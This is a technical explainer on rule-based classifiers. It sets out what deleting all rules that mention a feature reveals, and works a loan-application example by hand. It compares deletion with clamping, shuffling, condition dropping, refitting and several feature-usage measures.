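# Deleting a feature's rules from a rule set: what it shows about a model and how the remaining rules mislead

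## Rule sets and the purpose of deleting a feature's rules

A rule-based model uses if-then rules to assign cases, such as patients or loan applicants, to classes like "high risk" and "low risk". The features are the facts about a case that the rules test, such as age or blood pressure. Computer scientists have worked on learning such models from data since at least the 1970s, and the models remain popular where people want to see how a decision was made. Because anyone can read the rules, an obvious way to investigate what a feature does is to delete every rule that mentions it, leave the others as they are, and see what changes. This procedure, called *rule deletion*, is easy to carry out, but its result is harder to interpret because it depends on where the rules came from and what one means by the role of a feature.

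### Conditions, rules, lists and sets

A *condition* is one test on one feature, such as "age over 65". A *rule* joins one or more conditions to a class, such as "if age is over 65 and the patient smokes, then high risk". A rule applies to a case only if the case meets every condition. The rule's *coverage* is the share of cases it applies to.

In a *rule list* the order matters, and the first rule that a case satisfies decides its class. For example:

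1. If the patient exercises daily, then low risk.
2. Otherwise, if age is over 65 and the patient smokes, then high risk.
3. Otherwise, low risk.

The last line is the *default rule*, which has no conditions and assigns a class when no other rule matches. According to the textbook chapter *Decision Rules*, this class is often the most frequent one among the cases the other rules don't cover.

In a rule list, a rule's coverage can be larger than the share of cases it decides. Line 2 covers every smoker over 65, but line 1 has already decided the cases of those who exercise daily. Line 2 therefore decides only the cases of smokers over 65 who do not exercise daily, although it contains no condition on exercise.

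Without the word "otherwise", the first two lines form an unordered *rule set*, and a 70-year-old smoker who exercises daily now satisfies two rules with opposite conclusions. ("Rule set" also refers to any collection of rules, ordered or not.) Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, describe how an unordered set assigns a class. If no rule matches, the default rule gives the class. If all the matching rules agree, the set assigns their common class. If they disagree, the model needs a way to resolve the conflict, and a common choice is a majority vote, perhaps weighted by each rule's accuracy. Siala and colleagues also found that widely used rule-learning tools fail to avoid such conflicts.

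An ordered list of rules can often be rewritten as an unordered set with longer conditions. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2. Their ordered list is: if x1, then positive; otherwise, if x2, then positive; otherwise, negative. Their unordered set is: if x1, then positive; if x2, then positive; if neither, then negative. Both give the same result for all four combinations of x1 and x2.

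### Rules that are the model and rules that imitate it

Some models consist of rules from the outset. CORELS, the algorithm behind *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), learns short rule lists, and its lists for predicting reoffending test only age, gender and counts of past crimes. The rules in such a list are the model's whole decision procedure, so deleting one changes how the model decides. The same is true of a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which every branch ends in a class. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is a rule. Every case follows exactly one path, so ties never arise and the default rule is never used.

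Other rules describe a different kind of model. A random forest combines the answers of so many decision trees that a person can read any single path but not the whole collection. A neural network computes its output from layers of weighted sums and contains no list of rules to read. For models like these, researchers build a *surrogate*, a simpler model (here a rule set) that imitates the complex one. The practice is older than the present interest in explaining AI systems. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first rule-extraction method for neural networks to 1988.

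One way to obtain surrogate rules is to extract them from the model itself. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014) reads rules off the paths of a forest and then simplifies them by leaving out one condition at a time and discarding it if the rule's error hardly grows. In the paper's example, a rule has three conditions and an error of 0.1. Without its condition on the feature X2, the error would be 0.104. This rise of 4 per cent is below the chosen threshold of 5 per cent, so the condition is discarded. Leaving out the condition on X1 as well would raise the error to 0.3, so that condition stays. The simplified rule therefore no longer mentions X2, although the forest tested it on this path. Finally, the method arranges selected rules into a list with a default. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) points out that taking the rules from the forest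 does not guarantee that the finished list reproduces the forest's predictions.

The alternative is to ignore the inside of the model and fit rules to its outputs. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) estimate from the training data what typical inputs look like, draw many artificial inputs from that estimate, run the model on each, and grow a decision tree on the results. This works for any model you can run. It also makes the phrase "rules extracted from a forest" ambiguous. Three of the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compare grow a new forest on the original forest's predictions, then take their rules from the paths of the new forest rather than the one being explained.

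The usual measure of success for a surrogate is its *fidelity*, the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. If f is the model and T the surrogate, then

fidelity = (number of test cases x for which T(x) = f(x)) / (number of test cases).

This formula does not use the true classes of the cases, whereas accuracy compares a model's outputs with them. The two measures can differ considerably. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree to a neural network that predicted the origin of wines, and scored it with F1, a measure of classification success that runs from 0 to 1. The tree scored 0.913 against the network's outputs and 0.755 against the true origins. The network scored only 0.795 against the true origins, so the tree was a good imitation of a mediocre model. This is acceptable because a surrogate's task is to show what the model does, including its mistakes.

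It does become a defect when someone uses the surrogate to learn about the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, which is how fidelity is measured when the output is a number rather than a class, but only 67 per cent of the variation in the costs themselves. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78 per cent. The same argument applies to rule sets, because the definition of fidelity doesn't depend on the surrogate's form.

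Fidelity is measured on a finite collection of cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts it with full equivalence, where surrogate and model agree on every input in the domain. A surrogate with perfect fidelity on a thousand test patients may still disagree with the model on a patient unlike any of them. Fidelity also applies only to the complete rule set. Once someone deletes some of the rules, the rest no longer imitate any particular model, because nobody has made a matching change to the forest or the network.

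### What deletion is for

Deleting a feature from a rule set means removing every rule with at least one condition on that feature. The purpose is to find out what the feature contributes. One runs the full and reduced sets on the same cases, then compares their class distributions (here, the share of cases assigned to each class) and their *feature usage* (the share of rules that contain a condition on a given feature). If the share of patients classified as high risk drops from 30 to 12 per cent when the smoking rules are removed, this suggests that smoking was responsible for many of the high-risk classifications. If nothing changes, this suggests that the feature contributed nothing. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether these conclusions follow.

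People deleted rules long before anyone did so to explain a model, usually to make a rule set smaller. In 1995 *Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* described pruning as removing the rules or conditions that matter least to the error, and warned that in an ordered set each removal may affect all the rules further down. *Pruning Decision Rules by Reduct-Based Weighting and Ranking of Features* comes closest to rule deletion as defined here. It starts from the complete set and discards features, together with the rules that refer to them, until one feature is left, comparing performance with that of the complete set. This comparison is enough for pruning, which succeeds if the smaller set performs as well as the complete one, but explaining a model also requires knowing why the performance did not drop.

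It also matters whether the model is retrained after a rule is removed. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) describes rules of thumb for choosing from a menu of options and a trained component that sets each rule's weight. Its test removes one rule, retrains the weights and records the change in prediction error. Removing one little-used rule slightly reduced the error. This kind of test measures how well the other rules can compensate for the loss. Rule deletion involves no retraining, so the remaining rules are applied to cases that they did not decide before.

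The result also depends on how the rules are written. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's two equivalent models, a list and an unordered set, agree on every case before x1 is deleted. Deleting x1 from the list leaves "if x2, then positive; otherwise, negative". Deleting it from the unordered set also removes the last rule, because that rule mentions both features, and leaves only "if x2, then positive". The list now classifies a case without x2 as negative, but in the set that case matches no rule, so its class depends on whatever default someone supplies.

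"The role of a feature" can mean its role in the rule set, in the model that the rules describe, or in the world. If the rules are themselves the model, the first two are the same. Otherwise all three can differ, and evidence about one need not be evidence about another. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make a related point about measures of feature importance in general in *Null importance*. A feature can be irrelevant to a prediction function, irrelevant to predictive accuracy, or causally irrelevant to the outcome, and these coincide only under assumptions that one has to state and check. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which of these meanings to use depends on the application, and they contrast credit scoring with biological discovery.

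Bastani and colleagues report an example in which the rule set and the model clearly differ. They trained ten random forests to predict students' grades, with gender among the features, and fitted a small tree to each forest. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. The other three had no gender rules to delete, yet their forests still gave male and female students average predictions that differed by about 0.25 points on a 20-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for the seven forests whose trees included gender. This gap does not by itself show that the three forests used gender, because a difference between two groups' average predictions also reflects every other feature on which the groups differ.

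That complication is correlation, which means that the values of two features tend to go together, as age and the number of regular prescriptions do. When the correlation is strong, either feature can act as a *proxy* for the other because it carries much of the same information. If a rule set contains rules on both features and we delete the age rules, the prescription rules still pick out mostly older patients, so the classes may barely change however much the full set relied on age. If the rule learner instead used only prescriptions from the start, there are no age rules to delete, but the model still sorts patients largely by age. Which of two near-equivalent features gets into the rules can be a matter of luck. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes how random sampling and tie-breaking decide which one a tree tests first, after which the other has less to add. Proxies also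 make it hard to keep a feature out of a model altogether. As Bastani and colleagues note, a model trained without gender may reconstruct it from the remaining features.

Several kinds of work provide evidence on rule deletion, and they bear on different roles a feature can play. Logical analysis needs only the rules. It can prove which cases change class after a deletion, but not how common those cases are or why the feature matters outside the rule set. In a simulation, the researcher writes the process that produces the outcomes and therefore knows the right answer in advance. One of Mairhöfer and colleagues' settings, for example, has 20 features, of which only two affect the outcome. Results from a simulation are reliable for the simulated process but only suggestive for others. Comparing alternative rule sets of nearly equal accuracy can show whether prediction requires a feature or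 whether one particular set merely happens to use it. Real data show how strong correlations are in practice and what errors they lead to, but the true causes are seldom known. Experiments inside neural networks change the network's internal signals and check whether the output changes as the extracted rules predict, which tests whether the rules match how the model works.

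## The deletion procedure worked through by hand

Rule deletion requires only a set of rules and some cases to run them on. With a short list of rules and round numbers, anyone can do it with pencil and paper, following each case from one rule to the next.

### The steps

For a rule list, the procedure is:

1. Run the full list on the cases. For each case, record its class and the rule that decided it.
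2. Mark every rule that has at least one condition on the feature.
3. Delete the marked rules. Keep the others word for word, in the same order and with the same default.
4. Run the remaining rules on the same cases and record the same two facts.
5. Compare the class distribution (both the share of cases assigned to each class and the share of rules concluding each class), the feature usage, the number of cases that fall to the default rule, and the number of individual cases whose class has changed.

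If the rule set is unordered, the method of resolving conflicts also stays the same. The counting in step 5 is necessary because reading the rules is a poor substitute. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that in an unstructured collection of rules, it is hard to see even whether rules that share a condition tend to have the same outcome.

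The words "at least one" in step 2 make the procedure strict. In *Filtering Decision Rules Driven by Sequential Forward and Backward Selection of Attributes*, Zielosko, Stańczyk and Jabloński compare this policy with a lenient one that discards a rule only when it has no retained feature left. In their example of eight rules on five features, the fifth feature appears in three rules, each time alongside another feature, so rejecting it removes three rules under the strict policy and none under the lenient one. The gap is much larger in their real data, where the rules attribute passages of novels to one of two male writers by the frequency of common words and punctuation marks. The feature that comes last in one ranking of the 22 usable features appears in 3,433 of the 15,283 rules, but never alone. Rejecting it under the lenient policy therefore removes no rules, and those 3,433 still test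 the rejected feature.

### Four rules for loan applications

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan. Of these, 450 have both a missed payment and low savings, 50 have only a missed payment, 50 have only low savings, and 450 have neither. Half of each group is employed. A lender uses this list:

1. If the applicant has a missed payment and is not employed, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has low savings and is not employed, refuse.
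3. Otherwise, if the applicant has a missed payment and is employed, review.
4. Otherwise, if the applicant does not have low savings, approve.
5. Otherwise, approve (default).

The three features divide the applicants into eight groups, and the rules treat everyone in a group the same way. The table gives each group's class under the full list and after each deletion, with the deciding rule in brackets.

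| Missed payment | Low savings | Employed | Applicants | Full list | Missed-payment rules deleted | Savings rules deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 225 | refuse (1) | refuse (2) | refuse (1) |
| yes | yes | yes | 225 | review (3) | approve (default) | review (3) |
| yes | no | no | 25 | refuse (1) | approve (4) | refuse (1) |
| yes | no | yes | 25 | review (3) | approve (4) | review (3) |
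| no | yes | no | 25 | refuse (2) | refuse (2) | approve (default) |
| no | yes | yes | 25 | approve (default) | approve (default) | approve (default) |
| no | no | no | 225 | approve (4) | approve (4) | approve (default) |
| no | no | yes | 225 | approve (4) | approve (4) | approve (default) |

Adding up the groups gives the measures in step 5. The counts of rules leave out the default.

| Measure | Full list | Missed-payment rules deleted | Savings rules deleted |
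|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 275 | 250 | 250 |
| Applicants sent to review | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Applicants approved | 475 | 750 | 500 |
| Rules concluding refuse, review, approve | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Rules using missed payment | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Rules using savings | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Rules using employment | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Applicants falling to the default | 25 | 250 | 500 |
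| Applicants whose class changes | – | 275 | 25 |

Deleting the missed-payment rules removes rules 1 and 3, which decided 500 cases. All 250 people under review move to approval, because rule 3 was the only rule that led to a review. Another 25 people, who have a missed payment and no job but do not have low savings, move from refusal to approval, which brings the number of changed decisions to 275. The remaining 225 people are still refused, now by rule 2, because they have low savings and no job. Rule 2 decided 25 cases in the full list and now decides 250, although its wording is the same.

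Deleting the savings rules (rules 2 and 4), which decided 475 cases, changes the class of only 25 people. The other 450 were approved by rule 4 and are now approved by default. After this deletion, no remaining rule assigns "approve", yet the list approves half of all applicants. The share of rules that assign a class can therefore be quite different from the share of cases that receive it.

The difference between the two counts, 275 and 25, comes entirely from the rules, so it does not measure how much more a missed payment matters than low savings. The applicants are symmetrical in these two features, and swapping the labels "missed payment" and "low savings" would leave every number in the population the same. But under the rules, only a missed payment can lead to a review, and rule 4 only does what the default would do anyway.

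The same two rules mention savings before and after the deletion, so its usage rises from 2 of 4 rules to 2 of 2 only because the total number of rules has fallen. This rise is even easier to misread, because it looks as if savings has replaced the missing feature.

In a rule list, a case can change class only if a deleted rule decided it. If a surviving rule decided the case, the case failed every earlier rule and still fails those that remain, so the same rule decides it again. The number of changes therefore cannot exceed the number of cases that the deleted rules decided, which is 500 for missed payment and 475 for savings. This does not hold for an unordered set that settles conflicts by voting. Suppose an applicant matches two refusal rules, worth 30 and 20 votes, and one approval rule worth 40. Deleting the 20-vote rule turns a refusal by 50 to 40 into an approval by 40 to 30, although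 the applicant still matches the other refusal rule.

### Changes that the totals hide

Adding up the changes in the class totals, ignoring their signs, and dividing by two gives a lower limit on the number of cases that changed class. For the missed-payment deletion, the limit is (25 + 250 + 275) / 2 = 275, which is also the true number because no two groups moved in opposite directions. When groups do move in opposite directions, their movements cancel in the totals.

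Choosing a new default after the deletion can have this effect. Once the missed-payment rules are gone, the 250 applicants who are employed and have low savings match no rule. The full list sent 225 of them to review and approved 25. A common practice is to take the full list's classes as correct and choose the most frequent class among the unmatched cases, which would change the default to "review". The shortened list would then refuse 250 people, review 250 and approve 500. These totals are the same as after deleting the savings rules, but 75 people change class instead of 25. Fifty people who have a missed payment and whose savings are not low move to approval, half from refusal and half from review, while 25 employed people with low savings and no missed payment move from approval to review.

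*RRULES* (2021), which presents a rule-learning algorithm, suggests instead using the most frequent class in the training data as the default. A default chosen this way doesn't depend on which rules remain. Step 3 keeps the original default, however it was chosen, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of deleting rules with the effect of changing the default.

The cancellation can also be complete. Take the same applicants and this list:

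1. If the applicant has a missed payment and does not have low savings, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has low savings and no missed payment, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has low savings, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve (default).

In effect, this list refuses everyone with a missed payment and approves everyone else, 500 people each. Deleting the missed-payment rules, 1 and 2, leaves a list that refuses everyone with low savings and approves everyone else, again 500 each. But 100 people have changed class. The 50 with only a missed payment now get a loan, and the 50 with only low savings no longer do. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that missed payments had no effect, when the original decisions depended on nothing else. Counting the cases for each combination of old and new class in a table avoids this mistake.

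### Rule sets with rules for only one class

In some rule sets, every rule concludes the same class and the default supplies the other. Deleting rules can then move cases only towards the default. If every rule concludes "refuse" and the default is "approve", the set refuses an applicant when at least one rule matches. An applicant who matches a surviving rule also matched it before the deletion and was already refused, so deletion can turn refusals into approvals but never the reverse. This holds whatever the order of the rules or the method of voting, because the rules never disagree.

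The number of cases that change class equals the number that match a deleted rule and no surviving one. These changes cannot cancel each other out, so the totals show exactly how many cases changed class.

The drawback is that the direction of the change carries no information about the feature. Keep only the two refusal rules from the loan list, with approval as the default:

1. If the applicant has a missed payment and is not employed, refuse.
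2. If the applicant has low savings and is not employed, refuse.

The set refuses 275 people. Both rules mention employment, so deleting its rules brings refusals down to zero, and an unwary reader might infer that employment was what got people refused. The rules imply the opposite, since they refuse only people without a job. Condition dropping, which keeps both rules but removes their employment conditions, would raise refusals to 550. The two operations move the total in opposite directions because one takes away the grounds for refusal along with the exemption for employed people, and the other takes away the exemption alone. (Clamping, shuffling a feature's values among the cases, and refitting ask different questions again.)

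The same reasoning applies to a medical rule set in which every rule concludes "high risk". Deleting any feature's rules can only lower the number of high-risk patients or leave it unchanged, so a fall doesn't show whether the feature is harmful or protective. The useful information is the size of the fall and which patients are no longer classed as high risk.

### Measures of feature usage

The plain version of feature usage counts rules, so a rule that decides one case has the same weight as a rule that decides thousands. Redundant rules also affect the count. Removing rule 4 from the original loan list would change nobody's class, because the default approves the same people, but it would lower the usage of savings from 2 of 4 rules to 1 of 3. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, object that frequency counts ignore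 how much a feature affects the rules' effectiveness.

One improvement is to weight each rule by the share of cases it decides. In the full loan list, rules that mention savings decide 47.5 per cent of cases. After we delete the missed-payment rules, the savings rules decide 75 per cent, because they now settle cases that other rules used to settle. If we delete the savings rules instead, the plain usage of missed payment rises from 50 to 100 per cent, but its weighted usage stays at 50. Comparing plain and weighted usage therefore helps us distinguish a change in what the rules do from a change in how many rules there are.

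Some learning methods store other possible weights. A learning classifier system evolves a population of rules and keeps a record for each one. *Survival-LCS*, which adapts such a system to predict when an event will occur, lists each rule's accuracy, the number of training cases it matches and its number of virtual copies in the population. Weighting by copies would favour the rules that the learning process has duplicated.

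Zielosko and colleagues rank features mainly by the number of rules that mention them. They break ties first by how well the feature separates cases of different classes, then by the rule's support, meaning the number of training cases that match the rule and share its class. Their results also show that usage depends on the learning algorithm, so a feature that no rule uses can still be informative. For the male writers, the algorithm behind the usage ranking never put one feature in a rule, although that feature came second in a ranking based on how well each feature predicts the author by itself.

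All these versions credit a feature with the full weight of every rule that mentions it, so a rule with five features counts five times over. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, divide the credit instead. Their method, RuleFit, takes rules from many decision trees and combines them in a weighted sum:

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + …

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if case x satisfies rule k and 0 if it doesn't, and the coefficient aₖ is the amount that the rule adds to the prediction. (The full model also includes a straight-line term for each feature.) If sₖ is the rule's coverage in the training data, its importance is

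Iₖ = |aₖ| × √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)).

The square root is largest when a rule covers half the cases. It is zero when a rule covers every case or none, because the rule then has the same value for every case. A feature's importance is the importance of its own linear term plus the sum of Iₖ / mₖ over all the rules that mention it, where mₖ is the number of features in rule k.

In Friedman and Popescu's model of house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, one rule adds about $10,100 to the predicted median price but covers only five neighbourhoods. Its importance is 10.1 × √(0.0099 × 0.9901), or about 1.00. Another rule adds only $2,260 but covers 23 per cent of the neighbourhoods, so its importance is nearly the same, at 2.26 × √(0.23 × 0.77), or about 0.95. Each rule's importance is split equally among the features it tests, so the three features in the first rule receive about 0.33 each and the two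 in the second receive about 0.48 each.

A rule's RuleFit importance, Iₖ, measures exactly the effect of deleting that one rule from the model, if the constant a₀ is adjusted to keep the average prediction the same. The deletion moves the prediction for case x by |aₖ| × |rₖ(x) − sₖ|, and Iₖ is the root mean square of these movements over all cases. Adding up the shares for a feature's rules, however, need not give the effect of deleting them all. If two rules cover almost the same cases and have coefficients of +2 and −2, each has a sizeable importance, but deleting both changes almost nothing. Friedman and Popescu warn that their measures describe a rule's influence alongside the other rules, which may differ from its usefulness without them.

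The loan list is not a weighted sum, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But we can borrow its idea of equal division by splitting the cases each rule decides equally among the features in that rule. The next table compares the results with the effect of deletion. It also adds employment. Deleting that feature leaves only rule 4 and the default, which together approve everyone.

| Feature | Rules that mention it | Cases those rules decide | Cases after equal division | Class changes on deletion |
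|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2 of 4 | 500 | 250 | 275 |
| Low savings | 2 of 4 | 475 | 462.5 | 25 |
| Employment | 3 of 4 | 525 | 262.5 | 525 |

Savings is by far the most important feature under equal division and by far the least important under deletion. Rule 4 causes most of the disagreement. It decides 450 cases and mentions only savings, so equal division gives savings all the credit for them, but the default would decide those cases the same way. Usage measures record which rules decided the cases, while deletion also takes into account what would have happened without those rules.

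Equal division is only a convention, and a rule's conditions may contribute very unequally. Sirocchi and Verda replace it with a calculation that drops the feature's conditions from the rule and checks how much worse the rule becomes. They define a rule's *covering* as the share of cases in its own class that satisfy it, and its *error* as the share of cases in other classes that do. The feature's relevance to the rule is then

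(error without the feature's conditions − error with them) × covering.

Suppose a refusal rule matches 60 per cent of the people who would fail to repay a loan and 10 per cent of those who would repay. If dropping the rule's savings condition raised its match rate among those who would repay to 30 per cent, the relevance of savings would be (0.30 − 0.10) × 0.60 = 0.12. If dropping its employment condition raised that rate only to 12 per cent, the relevance of employment would be 0.012, a tenth as much. Unlike a plain count, this calculation requires knowing the true classes of the cases.

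Removing a condition can lower a rule's reliability, raise it, or leave it about the same, and a plain usage count doesn't distinguish these cases. *Relevance-Aware Rule* (2026), which simplifies the rules in decision trees, sorts conditions into these three groups, using a set tolerance to decide whether a change in reliability is large enough to count.

### Published uses of the procedure

The pruning experiments in *Pruning Decision Rules by Reduct-Based Weighting and Ranking of Features* also concern the authorship of texts. The rules distinguish between two female writers and, separately, between two male writers, using 24 features that are again the frequencies of common words and punctuation marks. The procedure removes features one at a time, starting with the lowest ranked. With rules learned from the unrounded frequencies, accuracy for the female writers rose from 86.12 per cent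 with all 24 features to 91.67 per cent with 11. For the male writers, it rose from 82.78 per cent with all 24 to 95.56 per cent with 13.

Deletion can increase accuracy because these sets settle conflicts by voting, and deleting rules can remove votes for the wrong author. The peak accuracies probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the same texts were used to measure accuracy and to identify the best stage. The paper recommends using separate data to decide when to stop. Near the end, so few rules remained in some sets that many texts matched none, and accuracy fell towards zero. A default rule would have hidden this drop. With two equally common authors, it would have got about half of the unmatched texts right, which is why step 5 counts the cases that fall to the default.

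Zielosko and colleagues run the strict policy in the opposite direction, starting with no features and admitting a rule only when all its features have been selected. At each stage, the rule set is the same as if all the unselected features had been deleted. For the female writers, one ranking reached perfect accuracy on the test texts with 11 features and 346 of the 4,121 rules. Those 346 rules averaged 3.6 conditions, against 4.8 in the full set. Strict deletion tends to leave shorter rules because a rule that mentions more features is more likely to mention a deleted one.

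The researchers know who wrote each text, but nobody knows how much each word matters, so these accuracy figures can't show whether deletion assigns features their correct roles. A literature search found no study that makes the full comparison in step 5 and checks its conclusions against a known truth.

Researchers have tested some of the usage measures in that way. Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 cases with 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. None of the 92 irrelevant features received more than 5 per cent of the importance of the relevant ones. Sirocchi and Verda created datasets with eight features, two to six of which were relevant, either singly or in combination. Their method distinguished features that were relevant singly from those that were relevant in combination. A standard importance score for decision trees only separated relevant features from irrelevant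 ones. Both tests support the usage measures, but they used random, uncorrelated feature values, and values in real data are usually correlated. Neither test deleted all of a feature's rules and reran the rest.

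## What deletion can show about cause

Deleting a feature's rules answers one causal question exactly: what class would the rule set assign to each case without those rules? Anyone can find out by running the shortened set, without estimating anything or assuming how the features relate to each other. When the missed-payment rules are deleted from the loan list, 275 of the 1,000 applicants change class. But people who delete rules usually want to know something more, such as whether missed payments were the reason for the refusals, or whether missing a payment makes someone more likely to default. The 275 changes aren't enough to answer either question, and other ways of removing the feature from the same list give different counts.

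### Five ways to remove a feature

Besides deletion, there are four common ways to remove a feature. *Clamping* and *shuffling* leave the rules alone and change the applicants' values of the feature. Clamping gives every applicant the same value, while shuffling redistributes the recorded values among the applicants at random. *Condition dropping*, introduced earlier with the two refusal rules, removes only the conditions on the feature. *Refitting* learns new rules without the feature.

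The table shows all five applied to missed payments. The refitted set in the last row uses only savings and employment, and matches the full list as closely as those two features allow.

| Operation on missed payment | Refused | Review | Approved | Class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full list) | 275 | 250 | 475 | – |
| Deletion | 250 | 0 | 750 | 275 |
| Clamping to "no" | 250 | 0 | 750 | 275 |
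| Clamping to "yes" | 500 | 500 | 0 | 475 |
| Condition dropping | 500 | 500 | 0 | 475 |
| Shuffling (average) | 375 | 250 | 375 | 375 |
| Refitting | 250 | 250 | 500 | 75 |

Clamping to "no" gives the same result as deletion because rules 1 and 3 both require a missed payment, so neither can match if nobody has one. Clamping to "yes" makes the missed-payment conditions true for everyone, which has the same effect as removing those conditions but keeping the rest of each rule. Rule 1 then refuses everyone without a job, rule 3 sends everyone else to review, and no one reaches rule 4.

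Half of the applicants have a missed payment, so shuffling gives each applicant an even chance of either value. The average number of refusals is therefore halfway between the two clamped results, at (250 + 500) / 2 = 375. In general, the average after shuffling is the average of the clamped results, weighted by the share of cases that have each value. Shuffling also breaks the link between missed payments and low savings, which go together in 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

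For each of the four combinations of savings and employment, the refitted set assigns the class that the full list gives most often. It agrees with the full list on 925 applicants because savings are linked to missed payments and can usually stand in for them. (Deleting the missed-payment rules and then changing the default to "review" happens to produce the same decisions.) The number of changed decisions, 75, measures how hard the feature is to replace. It would be just as small if the full list had used missed payments for every decision it made about these applicants. *RouteAlign* (2026), which matches tasks to language-model services, likewise notes of its own tests that the change measured after refitting reflects what the removed features contribute given the ones that remain.

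So the number of decisions that "depend on" missed payments is 275, 475, 375 or 75, and none of these is wrong, because they measure different things. Clamping shows what the list would do if nobody, or everybody, had missed a payment. Shuffling shows what it would do if the payment records contained no information about the applicants. Refitting shows how well a lender could imitate the list without those records.

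### When deletion equals clamping

Clamping is easier to interpret than deletion because it compares applicants who differ in one respect and go through the same list of rules. It would therefore help to know when the two methods give the same result.

Clamping a feature means fixing it at one value, so each condition on it is either true for everyone or false for everyone. If any of a rule's conditions on the feature is false, the rule can never match, and if they are all true, the rule behaves as though they had been dropped. Clamping therefore deletes some of the feature's rules and drops conditions from the others. It has the same effect as deleting all of the feature's rules if the chosen value makes at least one condition on the feature false in each of them.

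For example, suppose one rule requires "age over 65" and another "age under 30". Clamping age to 45 disables both, so it gives the same classes as deleting them. If the conditions are "age over 40" and "age under 50", no age makes both false.

The result also requires that an unmatched rule has no effect on the decision. This is true of a rule list, which skips unmatched rules, and of a vote among the matching rules. But if a set refuses an applicant when at least half of all its rules match, unmatched rules do affect the decision, because deleting them lowers the number of matches needed and clamping doesn't.

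Employment fails the test. Rules 1 and 2 require that the applicant has no job, and rule 3 requires that the applicant has one.

| Operation on employment | Refused | Review | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Clamping to "yes" | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Clamping to "no" | 550 | 0 | 450 |

If everyone has a job, rule 3 sends all 500 people with a missed payment to review. If nobody has one, rules 1 and 2 refuse all 550 people with a missed payment or low savings. Deleting all three rules leaves a list that approves everybody, which the full list would not do no matter which applicants had jobs. The result is true of the shortened list, but it doesn't show what would happen if people gained or lost work.

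Deletion and clamping can also agree by coincidence. Rule 2 requires low savings and rule 4 requires savings that are not low, so no savings value disables both rules. Yet clamping savings to "not low" gives 250 refusals, 250 reviews and 500 approvals, the same as deletion. The results match because rule 4 then approves everyone who reaches it, and the default would approve the same people if the rule were deleted. If rule 4 led to a review instead, the results would differ.

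Clamping and shuffling change only the inputs, so two lists that agree on every possible applicant must give the same results under either method. Deletion and condition dropping edit the rules, so their results can depend on how the rules are written and ordered. For example, moving rule 3 to the top of the loan list changes no one's class, because rule 3 applies only to people with jobs and rules 1 and 2 apply only to people without. But if we then drop the employment conditions, the reordered list assigns 500 people to review and 50 to refusal, while the original list assigns all 550 to refusal.

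Employment is unrelated to the other two features in this population, so shuffling it leaves the average totals at 275, 250 and 475, the same as in the full list, even though an average of 275 people change class. Shuffling therefore requires comparing individual cases as well as totals, just as deletion does.

### Dropping conditions and removing rules in practice

Dropping conditions is useful when some facts about a case are missing. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, consider decisions in which someone collects features one at a time, like a doctor ordering tests. Their method drops every condition on an unknown feature and discards any rule with no conditions left. It then re-estimates each remaining rule's *confidence*, which is the share of training cases matching the shortened rule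 that belong to the rule's class. They warn that without this step, the model would wrongly treat the missing conditions as satisfied.

The loan list shows how much re-estimation matters. Dropping the missed-payment conditions turns rule 1 into "if not employed, refuse" and rule 3 into "if employed, review". Taking the full list's classes as correct, rule 1 is now right for 275 of the 500 people it matches, a confidence of 55 per cent, and rule 3 has a confidence of 50 per cent. Rule 2 is right for everyone it matches and rule 4 for 90 per cent. If the matching rule with the highest confidence decides, the result is 250 refusals, 250 reviews and 500 approvals, and 75 people change class. Re-estimation makes dropping the conditions equivalent to refitting rather than to clamping to "yes".

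Condition dropping also underlies the relevance score of Sirocchi and Verda, the rise in a rule's error times its covering. To combine the scores from different rules, they first link each pair of features i and j with the strength

1 − ∏ₖ (1 − pₖᵢ × pₖⱼ × qₖ),

where pₖᵢ is the score of feature i in rule k, and qₖ, the rule's covering times one minus its error, rates the rule itself. A feature's importance is the sum of its links, including a link with itself, after rescaling. They applied this to decision trees, to rules extracted from a neural network and to two other kinds of rule learner, one of which is the logic learning machine. (The paper abbreviates this to "LLM", which has nothing to do with language models.) On the records of 768 patients, all four methods produced rules in which blood glucose was the most important feature for detecting diabetes.

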